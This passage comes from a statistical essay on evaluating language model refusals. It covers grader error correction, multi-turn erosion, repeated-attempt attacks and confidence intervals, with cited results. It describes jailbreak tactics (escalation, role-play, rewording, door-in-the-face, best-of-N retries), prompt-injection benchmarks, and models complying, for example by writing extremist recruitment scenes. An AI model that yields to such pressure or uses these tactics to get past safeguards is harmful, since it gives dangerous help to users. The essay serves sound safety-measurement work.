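High agreement can also be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two graders read 1,000 conversations and each flags ten as dangerous, but they flag entirely different ones. They agree on 980 conversations, or 98 percent, but on none of those flagged as dangerous. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. In one group of 36 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Jordan's graders agreed 86.1 percent of the time, but chance alone would have produced agreement of about 82 percent, so kappa was only 0.21.

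Graders can agree and still be wrong, so a tester also needs to check them against human labels. Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand, mostly ones he expected to be difficult for the graders. The two graders had agreed with each other on 89 of these, and Jordan agreed with them on 81 of the 89. In seven of the other eight, the graders had labelled the reply a refusal or a partial answer, while Jordan labelled it compliance.

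These counts give a rough estimate of both kinds of error. Of the 29 replies Jordan considered compliant, the graders recognised 22, or 76 percent. Of the 60 he considered refusals or partial answers, they recognised 59, or 98 percent. The sample is small, deliberately difficult and not about biology, and one person supplied the correct answers. It still shows that a grader can be very good at recognising refusals and much worse at recognising compliance.

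### What grading errors do to a low rate

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly compliant conversations that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it correctly passes. If *p* is the true rate of residual compliance, the grader will on average report

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The reported rate includes both the real failures that the grader catches and its false alarms. Suppose a model gave dangerous help in 100 of 10,000 conversations, and the grader has 90 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity. The grader would catch 90 of the 100 failures, but it would also wrongly flag 2 percent of the 9,900 acceptable conversations, or 198. With 288 flags in total, the tester would report residual compliance of 2.9 percent when the true rate is 1 percent, and about two thirds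 of the flags would be false.

The same grader distorts other rates by different amounts:

| True residual compliance | Rate the grader reports | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 8% |

If a model gives dangerous help in 20 percent of conversations, the grader's missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel out. As the true rate approaches zero, false alarms make up most of the reported failures, and even a model that never gave dangerous help would appear to fail in 2 percent of conversations. If a developer halved the true rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the reported rate would fall only from 2.9 to 2.4 percent.

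A change in the grader can also look like a change in the model. If the grader's specificity fell from 98 to 97 percent, the reported rate would rise from 2.9 to 3.9 percent even if the model behaved exactly as before. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that some apparent improvements between models may come from grading errors of this kind.

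### Correcting the rate

If the tester knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra recovers the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0088 ÷ 0.88, which gives 1 percent. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to correct estimates from imperfect screening tests. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models that grade other models.

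The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a set of conversations graded by both people and the grading model. When the rate is low, a small error in specificity can make the corrected rate badly wrong. Suppose the true specificity is 98 percent but the calibration set suggests 99 percent. The corrected rate is then 2.1 percent, about twice the true rate of 1 percent. If the calibration set suggests 97 percent, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible. An error in sensitivity has a much smaller effect. Using 80 percent instead of the true 90 percent gives a corrected rate of 1.1 percent.

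Lee and colleagues derive a margin of error that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √[ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

Here *o* is the observed rate, *n* the number of test conversations, *p* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The calibration set contains *m*₀ acceptable conversations and *m*₁ compliant ones. With 1,000 test conversations and 200 calibration conversations of each kind, the example gives 1 percent plus or minus about 2.5 points, so the tester couldn't rule out a rate of zero or 3 percent.

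About three quarters of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, so running more test conversations helps little. Even an unlimited number would leave a margin of about 2.2 points. People would have to label roughly 3,800 acceptable conversations to reduce the margin to half a point. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the whole interval to 10 points. An interval that wide may be good enough for a model that answers 30 percent of questions correctly, but it is useless for a failure rate of 1 percent.

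A tester can use the labels more efficiently by dividing them unevenly between acceptable and compliant conversations. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten conversations of each kind as a pilot, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind adds more uncertainty. In this example, nearly all of the remaining labels should go to acceptable conversations, which are easy to find. Compliant ones are scarce, and at a true rate of 1 percent, a person would have to read about 20,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 200.

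The tester could instead collect compliant conversations from elsewhere, for example from a model without safety training. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the calibration set has a different make-up from the test, as long as the grader makes errors at the same rate in both. But a model without safety training may give blatant answers that any grader would catch, while the failures that matter in a well-trained model may be subtle. The calibration set would then overstate the grader's sensitivity, and the corrected rate would be too low.

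A grader may also handle one model's style better than another's, which makes the two models harder to compare. The phrase matcher overcounted GPT-5 mini's refusals and undercounted Opus 5's, so no single correction could have fixed both figures. A tester would need to calibrate the grader separately for each model.

The formula also cannot make up for a bad grader. When the sum of sensitivity and specificity is close to 100 percent, the grader does little better than guessing, and the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that corrected estimates can become unstable when the calibration set is small. In its biology results, diagnostic checks could show that a comparison was unreliable but could not fully correct it when the grader was poor.

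The correction also treats the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling their differences. In dangerous biology, the labels would have to come from specialists, who may disagree about whether a vague answer would help someone make a weapon. If specialists disagree on two acceptable conversations in every hundred, a measured specificity of 98 percent may reflect their differences as much as the grader's mistakes. Weidener and colleagues asked a domain expert to review about 26 replies, a tenth of those on which their graders had split three ways. A sample of that size can reveal recurring mistakes, but it is far too small to estimate an error rate of 1 or 2 percent.

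When failures are very rare, having experts read every flagged conversation is more practical than correcting the total. In the example, they would read 288 conversations instead of 10,000 and discard the 198 false alarms. They would still miss the ten failures that the grader did not flag. Finding those would mean searching the 9,712 unflagged conversations, of which only about one in a thousand is a real failure.

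## Do models give way more often as a conversation goes on?

A model is more likely to give dangerous help at some point in a long conversation than in a short one, even if its chance of doing so is the same on every turn, because the user has more chances to get it. If that chance is 0.5 percent per turn, regardless of what happened in earlier turns, 95.1 percent of conversations will be free of such help after 10 turns and 90.5 percent after 20.

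Erosion means the chance of failure per turn rises as the conversation goes on. If the chance started at 0.5 percent and grew by half a percentage point each turn, only 75.6 percent of conversations would get through 10 turns without a failure. If a model fails at a constant rate, its developer has to lower that rate or limit the number of attempts, but if it erodes, the developer has to find out what in the earlier turns makes it give way.

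### Telling accumulation from erosion

The appropriate response rate can't separate the two, because it records only whether a conversation stayed acceptable to the end. A tester also needs to know the turn at which each conversation first failed. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of how long models keep to correct factual answers under pressure, borrows two measures from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. Survival is the share of conversations with no failure so far. The hazard *h* is the share of those still clean that fail at the next turn. They are linked by

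survival after *t* turns = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₜ)

The hazard at a given turn is the share of conversations with no earlier failure that fail at that turn. If 5 of 1,000 conversations fail at the first turn and 10 of the remaining 995 fail at the second, the hazard has doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent. A rising hazard is a sign that the model's refusals weaken as the conversation goes on. If the hazard stays constant, total failures still grow, but only because each turn adds another chance to fail.

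Survival can never go up, so a falling curve does not show that models give way more often as a conversation goes on. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) follows small text-and-image models over ten turns, and survival often drops below 50 percent for those without the study's safety training. That is a poor result, but a constant hazard of 7 percent per turn would also produce it.

The average turn of the first failure is also weak evidence that models give way more often as a conversation goes on. *MUSE* (2026) reports averages of roughly four to seven turns for successful attacks on six models, with a warning that these figures exclude attacks that never succeeded. If a model had a constant 0.5 percent chance of failing at each turn and conversations were limited to ten turns, the first failure would come at about turn 5.5 on average among the conversations in which it failed.

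Failures accumulate even in ordinary conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests for unwanted habits such as flattery. All 15 models tested on both single queries and conversations showed at least one such habit in a larger share of the conversations, partly because a conversation contains several replies to judge. The best model, Grok 4.7, showed one in 32 percent of single queries and 39 percent of conversations. If each reply independently had a 32 percent chance of showing a habit, the chance of seeing one in just two replies would be 54 percent. The comparison is rough because the queries and conversations were different sets, but it gives no sign that the model got worse as conversations went on.

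### Following the rate reply by reply

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, provide the most direct evidence that models give way more often as a conversation goes on. They gave three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) one request for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons of an unspecified kind. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same aim. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, graded every reply.

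Because the grades apply to single replies, the share of safe replies doesn't fall merely because a conversation contains more of them. It fell a long way all the same:

| Model | Safe first replies, weapons request | Safe sixth replies | Safe 51st replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | 100% | 52% | 36% |

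On the medical request, the share of safe replies fell from 85–100 percent at the start to 15–28 percent at the end.

A constant hazard can't easily explain the weapons results. If conversations stay unsafe after one unsafe reply, GPT-OSS-20B would need a hazard of about 11 percent per reply to fall from 100 to 55 percent safe in five further replies. But then about one in nine first replies would also have been unsafe, and none was, so the hazard must have risen after the first reply. It can't have stayed at 11 percent, or almost no conversations would still have been safe at the 51st reply. Either the hazard fell again or the models sometimes returned to safe replies after unsafe ones. Salmani and Lewis kept grading after the first unsafe reply, so we can't tell which from their averages.

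Salmani and Lewis also checked whether the model's replies got worse simply because the simulated user became more aggressive. Llama Guard rated more of the user's messages as safe later in the conversation, even as the replies kept getting worse. This doesn't rule out that explanation, because an innocent-looking follow-up can still pursue a harmful aim. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length itself causes the decline, because the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier concessions all grow together. Their results come from two requests and one automated grader, which may have scored replies more harshly as the conversation became more hostile.

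Models may be especially likely to give way after declining to answer. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) describes medical dialogues in which a user kept suggesting wrong answers. Larger models were good at sticking to a correct answer, but three of them lost 29.5, 41.5 and 50 percentage points when defending a correct decision not to answer. They abstained because the right answer wasn't available, not because the request was dangerous, so the result is only suggestive for refusals.

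Models can also fail early, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the biology test cases it failed. In conversations like those, the risk of a first failure is highest at the start and falls as the user's aim becomes clear. Although the user has more chances to press for an answer in a longer conversation, the model also has more evidence of what the user wants.

### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

The models in Salmani and Lewis's study are small compared with leading commercial systems. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models (those available only through their developers' services) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both researchers work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if customers conclude that a model's own refusals aren't enough.

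Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model. The attacker could adapt from turn to turn, using general tactics such as role-play, gradual escalation and rewording a refused request. The attack success rate ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 percent on single prompts and from 7.89 to 88.30 percent in conversations.

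| Model | Attack success, single prompts | Attack success, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The models ranked quite differently in conversations than on single prompts, so choosing a model from single-prompt scores alone can be misleading. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were almost level on single prompts, but in conversations attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. Nova 2 Lite was among the less resistant models on single prompts but the most resistant of all 15 in conversations. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by almost 45 percentage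 points.

The Nova results also show why the gap between the two columns does not measure erosion. A conversation that opens with a given request must be at least as likely to include a failure as that request alone. Yet all three Nova models did better in conversations, by 26 to 35 points, so the two halves of the test must differ in something besides length. Conley and Chang paired the tests by model, not by request, and sorted the requests in each half under different categories. They describe their results as comparative, not causal.

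The multi-turn rate is also hard to interpret because it is the share of attacks that succeeded, and a conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. For Claude Opus 4.5, a rate of 11.16 percent could mean that attacks succeeded in about 11 percent of conversations, if the successes were clustered in the same conversations, or in as many as 54 percent, if each success was in a different one.

The study provides little evidence on weapons specifically, because Conley and Chang name no category for biology or chemistry in their text. The multi-turn categories they name include murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. They tested most combinations of model and category with five attacks, so a single success changes the rate by 20 percentage points. They also chose prompts partly because those prompts had worked before, so the rates describe hard cases, not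 typical use.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* mentions an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, in which multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. Additional turns had no consistent effect in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares refusals after one exchange with refusals at the end of longer tasks in which a model works with software tools. The two refusal rates differed by 6.3 points on average across eight models, but four models refused more often in the longer tasks and four refused less often. This may be because the additional turns came from the work itself and not from a user pressing for a different answer.

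### What the earlier turns contain

An experiment can isolate the effect of earlier turns by changing only those turns and keeping the final request the same. Jordan ran such an experiment to test the door-in-the-face technique, which relies on a finding from social psychology that people are more likely to grant a modest request after refusing a larger one. In the original field experiment with people, the technique raised agreement from 16.7 to 50 percent.

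Jordan wrote 60 questions that each asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Nine models received each question ten times under each of four conditions: alone, after a harmless factual question on the same subject, after a larger version of the same request, and after a larger request on an unrelated subject. The larger requests were so extreme that the models nearly always declined them. The table shows how often four of the models answered the final question.

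| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a larger version of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The technique more than doubled Opus 5's answer rate and reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's to nearly zero, although the two had similar rates when Jordan asked directly. Asking a harmless question first lowered the answer rate for all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. If additional turns alone made models more likely to answer, the rates would have risen.

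Every model answered more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one, so asking for less has some effect on all of them. The models differ in how they react to having just refused something, which helps explain the pattern. Refusing an unrelated request raised the rate at which Opus 5 answered the next question by 16.8 points and lowered Haiku 4.5's rate by 30.5 points.

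Jordan also tried the technique on requests from public test sets that the models sometimes refused, most of which sought usable material. No model became significantly more likely to comply, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often. The requests excluded the most harmful category, and the conversations had only two turns, so the experiment can't show what happens under long pressure. It does show that the same conversation history can make one model more likely to comply and another less likely, so a tester who studied only one of them would draw the wrong general conclusion.

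Anthropic's reviews of its own test conversations suggest that the content of the turns also matters. Reviewers found that Claude Opus 4.7 usually detected when a user was moving step by step towards harm. In a test about romance scams, it helped with an ordinary dating profile, then refused three differently worded requests to help invent a false identity. In the third refusal, it described how the user's requests had progressed. However, it accepted harmless or professional explanations more readily than Opus 4.6 did. In a test about violent extremism, where the user presented the request as creative writing, the model pointed out the escalation but kept writing scenes about recruitment, with disclaimers.

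Anthropic attributes both behaviours to Opus 4.7 giving a lot of weight to how the user frames the current message. The model refuses when open escalation makes that message look bad, but it may help, despite what came before, when a plausible new reason makes the message look acceptable. Each turn gives the user another chance to find a convincing reason, even if the model is no more likely to give way on later turns than on earlier ones.

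Claude Mythos 5 did better at judging the conversation as a whole. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert political campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. The model declined the later requests because of what its earlier answers added up to. In tests about violent extremism, it also rejected attempts to "start fresh" partway through. A long conversation can therefore make a model like this less likely to keep helping.

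These reviews explain behaviour that a percentage would not show, but they don't measure how common it is. Anthropic's staff chose the examples from tests of the company's own models, and no published example concerns biology or chemistry.

### Is it mostly repeated trying?

A rival explanation for high multi-turn success is that a conversation mainly gives the attacker more tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

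1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Some attack methods may succeed more often partly because they get more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this explanation. When five automated attack methods were given the same limits on turns and retries, some lost much of their advantage. Published rates for the same model can also differ widely. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo measured a rise from 4.3 to 78.5 percent for GPT-5.2 in multi-turn attacks, while Conley and Chang measured a rise from 4.74 to 23.50 percent for that model. The starting points are nearly the same, so most of the difference probably comes from how each tester ran and graded the conversations.

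Prompt injection tests show the effect of repeated attempts more clearly, because testers report success rates after one attempt and after several. These tests don't cover weapons requests, and the comparison here shows only how success rates change with the number of attempts. The first three rows come from the benchmark Anthropic used to compare Opus 5 with other developers' models. The last two come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes.

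| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success within that number | If attempts were independent with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

Repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but always less than the formula predicts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured rate is little more than half the predicted one. The most likely reason is that the test scenarios aren't equally vulnerable. If the model gave way on 14 percent of attempts in 22 percent of scenarios, and never in the rest, a single attempt would succeed 3.1 percent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 19.7 percent of the time. Those figures almost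 match the measured ones. After a few attempts, the attacker has already succeeded in most of the vulnerable scenarios, so further attempts are mostly spent on scenarios where the model won't give way.

This always works in the same direction. When the chance of success varies between requests, putting the average chance into the formula overstates the result. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore estimate how the chances are spread, using a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts *N*, they obtain

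share of requests that have resisted every attempt ≈ *C* × *N*^(−*α*)

where *C* and *α* depend on the spread. A small *α* means that many requests are very hard to break, so success rises slowly. With 100 attempts per request, their method predicted success within 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 points for a simpler method.

Under this rule, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the resisting share by the same factor. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share fell from 66.4 percent after 10 attempts to 37 percent after 100, whereas the simple formula would predict almost zero after 100. If the pattern held, about 21 percent would still resist after 1,000 attempts.

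Attack methods can also change rank as the number of attempts grows, because their success rates rise at different speeds. Feng and colleagues compared two methods on GPT-4.1 mini, and the one that did worse on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the 15th. Which attack appears more dangerous can therefore depend on whether a test allows one attempt or 15, even if neither test contains an error.

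Differences in vulnerability between test cases can also hide erosion. Suppose one test case in ten has a constant hazard of 5 percent per turn and the others never fail. Across all conversations, the hazard starts at 0.5 percent and drops to about 0.3 percent by the eleventh turn, because many of the weak cases have already failed. The model seems to become more careful, although its behaviour hasn't changed. If erosion were also occurring, it could offset this drop and keep the overall hazard flat. A tester would have to track the hazard within each test case to detect the erosion.

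A tester could separate erosion from retrying by sending the same messages once as a single conversation and once as a series of fresh conversations. If the single conversation obtained more dangerous help, the history must have contributed. Salmani and Lewis's data allow a rough comparison. The first replies in their shorter experiment were in effect 20 fresh attempts at the weapons request for each model, and none of the 60 succeeded. By the sixth reply within a conversation, 39 to 48 percent of replies were unsafe. Repeating the same opening request would be very unlikely to have produced that rate. But the follow-up messages were also worded differently, and some of them might have worked as opening requests.

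When a request is tried several times, the measured success rate also depends on how successes are counted. *The Great Pretender* (2026) compares two rules. The first counts a request as broken if at least one attempt succeeds, and the second counts it only if all of them do. If a request succeeds half the time, the chance that it counts as broken after five attempts is 97 percent under the first rule and 3 percent under the second. The second rule is useful for finding attacks that work reliably, but the first is closer to what a persistent user would find.

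## When is a difference of a few percentage points more than chance?

Suppose a developer runs 100 biology conversations with each of two models. Model A behaves acceptably in 98 and model B in 96, so their appropriate response rates differ by two percentage points. Only six conversations failed, two for A and four for B.

If the models were equally good, each failure would be about as likely to come from one as from the other, like the toss of a coin. Six tosses split evenly less than a third of the time, so in about 68 percent of such tests, one model would have at least four of the six failures and look at least two points worse. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if two equally good models would produce one that large in fewer than 5 percent of tests. To reach that threshold, B would need nine or ten failures, depending on the method of calculation.

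### The margin around each rate

A tester wants to know a model's true rate, meaning the rate it would have over an unlimited number of similar conversations. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around the measured rate, calculated so that it contains the true rate in 95 percent of repeated tests. The standard formula is

*p* ± 1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* ]

where *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of conversations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language model tests. For model A it gives 95.3 to 100.7 percent, although no model can behave acceptably more than 100 percent of the time.

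Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula depends on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Averages of small samples may not follow the curve closely enough. In simulated tests with 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

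Those simulations covered true rates from 0 to 100 percent, and the formula does worse near either end. For a model with a true rate of 98 percent, the interval from 100 conversations misses the true rate in about 13 percent of tests. In nearly all of those misses, the model by chance did not fail in any conversation, so the formula gave 100 percent plus or minus zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead:

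[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

It moves the middle of the range towards 50 percent and never goes below 0 or above 100.

| Model | Acceptable conversations | Standard interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 of 100 | 95.3–100.7% | 93.0–99.4% |
| B | 96 of 100 | 92.2–99.8% | 90.2–98.4% |

The two Wilson intervals overlap for most of their length, but two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is significant, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Its margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which gives a gap of 2 points plus or minus 4.7. The results are therefore compatible with anything from B being 2.7 points better to A being 6.7 points better.

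A difference that isn't significant still contains some information. Bowyer and colleagues also describe a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every true rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. For this example, it gives a 78 percent probability that A's true rate is higher. Someone who had to choose on this evidence alone should choose A, but would have about a 22 percent chance of picking the worse model.

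### Two points, or twice as many failures

The same data can be described as a fall in the rate of acceptable conversations from 98 to 96 percent or as a doubling of failures from two to four. For dangerous requests, the number of failures matters more. At these rates, 10,000 comparable requests would lead to 200 failures for A and 400 for B.

However, the ratio is just as uncertain as the difference, so the word "doubled" makes the evidence sound much stronger than it is. The ratio's 95 percent interval runs from about 0.4 to 11, which means B might fail less than half as often as A or more than ten times as often.

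In a similar case from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model responded appropriately in 96 percent of child safety conversations (plus or minus 3), compared with 99 percent (plus or minus 2) for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference of 3 points has a margin of error of about 3.6, so it could be due to chance, even though the failure rate rose fourfold, from 1 to 4 percent. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the two models did not differ significantly in any risk area.

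A very large test can have the opposite problem, producing a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance but may be too small to matter. For a harder single-turn test in the same card, Anthropic generated 5,000 harmful prompts in each of 14 policy areas. Opus 4.6 gave harmless replies to 99.18 percent and Opus 4.5 to 99.28 percent. This gap of a tenth of a point was statistically significant, which Anthropic attributes partly to the large number of samples, but its reviewers found no meaningful difference in safety.

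### How many conversations would be enough?

The power of a test is its chance of finding a significant difference when the models really do differ by a given amount. Testers often aim for 80 percent. If conversations are independent, so that the outcome of one gives no hint about another, the number needed per model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ) + *p*ᵦ(1 − *p*ᵦ) ] ÷ (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)²

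The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For true rates of 98 and 96 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or roughly 1,140 conversations per model.

| True rates of the two models | Independent conversations needed per model |
|---|---|
| 98% and 88% | 100 |
| 98% and 93% | 270 |
| 98% and 96% | 1,140 |
| 98% and 97% | 3,820 |
| 99.9% and 99.8% | 23,500 |

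In the last row, failures also double, from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. The rarer the failures, the more conversations a tester needs to notice that they have doubled.

With 100 conversations per model, a test has about a one in ten chance of detecting a true difference between 98 and 96 percent. The Opus 4.6 test averaged about 98 conversations per risk area. Anthropic found no significant difference, which makes a fall of ten points or more unlikely in an area of that size, but the test would usually have missed a fall of two or three points.

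Miller reaches a similar figure from a different example. He assumes that the difference between two models' scores on a question, each from 0 to 1, has a variance of 1/9. Detecting a gap of 3 points would then take about 969 independent questions, so he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. Anthropic's multi-turn test is close to that size, with 980 conversations in total, but each risk area has only about a tenth of them. These calculations also don't account for grading errors, which would add to the uncertainty.

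### When a model never fails

Suppose a third model, C, behaves acceptably in all 100 conversations. The standard formula gives a margin of zero, as if the test had proved that C never fails. But if the conversations are independent, a model that fails 2 percent of the time would still behave acceptably in all 100 of them in 13 percent of tests.

The rule of three gives a more sensible limit. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance that all *n* conversations are clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *f* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so a tester who has seen no failures can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. For C, the limit is 3 percent.

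Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports several perfect scores. On claude.ai, the model refused all 300 harmful prompts about elections, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 percent on such prompts. The card's single-turn child safety results give a margin of error for a score of 99.95 percent but not for a score of 100 percent, which a reader could easily take to mean that the perfect score is certain.

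To show that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, a tester would need 3,000 independent conversations without a failure. If the model failed in one conversation, the tester would need about 4,740 in total to support the same claim.

### Ten test cases run ten times

So far the 100 conversations have been independent. In a multi-turn test, they might instead be ten test cases run ten times each. Runs of the same test case share an aim and tactics, so if the model handles one badly, it is more likely to handle the others badly too. Repeated runs therefore provide less new information than conversations from new test cases would.

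The effective sample size is the number of independent conversations that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ [ 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* ]

Here *n* is the total number of conversations and *m* is the number per test case. The intraclass correlation, *ρ* (rho), is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between test cases. If the model has the same chance of failing in every test case, *ρ* is 0 and the 100 conversations count as 100 independent observations. If it always passes some test cases and always fails the others, *ρ* is 1 and the 100 conversations count as only ten, because all ten runs of a test case give the same result.

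When failures are rare and come from a few vulnerable test cases, *ρ* is roughly the failure rate within those cases. A value of 0.5 therefore describes a model that fails about half the time in those cases and never in the others. With that value, the 100 conversations give as much information as 100 ÷ 5.5, or about 18, independent ones. The table shows how this affects model B's result.

| *ρ* | Effective sample size | Approximate Wilson interval for model B |
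|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90.2–98.4% |
| 0.04 | 74 | 88.8–98.6% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 76.5–99.4% |
| 0.74 | 13 | 71.5–99.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 66.8–99.7% |

The value of 0.5 for *ρ* is an assumption, and the right value varies by test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured about 0.04 on a coding test whose tasks belong to 12 software projects, and about 0.74 on school mathematics problems, where a single template produces many variants of the same question. Ten runs of one test case are probably more like ten variants of a template than ten tasks from one project, but the simulated user's changing messages may lower *ρ*. Claude Opus 4.6's lower biology score came mainly from failing particular test cases more consistently, so *ρ* was probably well above zero there.

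Qiu also measured how much scores varied across repeated samples of 100 mathematics problems. When each problem had its own template, the scores had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 2.7 points. When the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time. The simple formula with *ρ* predicted that the spread would grow 2.8 times, but it grew about 3.5 times. It grew more than predicted because each sample of 100 templates included much of the limited supply of templates, which made those scores unusually steady.

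Running the same ten test cases more times barely helps. With *ρ* at 0.5, running each case 100 times instead of ten would raise the effective sample size only from 18.2 to 19.8, and no number of runs could raise it above 20. To detect the gap between 98 and 96 percent, the tester would need 627 test cases run ten times each, or about 6,270 conversations per model. If each case ran only once, 1,140 conversations would be enough, but the tester would need 1,140 test cases.

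Ten test cases are also too few to give a reliable estimate of *ρ*. Qiu suggests taking the estimate from earlier results. In the coding test, data from ten earlier systems predicted the extra spread for a typical new system to within 3 percent, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. A developer that has run the same test cases on several older models could use those results to estimate *ρ* for refusals.

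Whether to make this correction depends on what the tester wants to conclude. The effective sample size treats the ten test cases as a sample from all the biology scenarios the experts might have written. If the tester only wants to know how the model would do on the same ten cases again, differences between them create no uncertainty, because the cases won't change. With *ρ* at 0.5, model B's margin of error is about 2.7 points for those ten cases and about 9 points for biology scenarios in general. The standard formula gives 3.8 points, which is too wide for the ten cases and much too narrow for biology scenarios in general.

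### The margins Anthropic prints

Anthropic's multi-turn election test for Opus 5 runs 12 scenarios ten times each. On claude.ai the model responded appropriately in 91 percent of the 120 conversations, and the card gives a margin of 5 points. The standard formula gives 5.1 points for 120 independent conversations, so the printed margin probably doesn't account for the grouping of conversations into scenarios. If *ρ* were 0.5, the margin for election requests in general would be about 12 points.

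The card also gives margins for child safety and for suicide and self-harm. The results below are for the API without a system prompt. The margin for each difference is calculated by combining the two printed margins.

| Multi-turn test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
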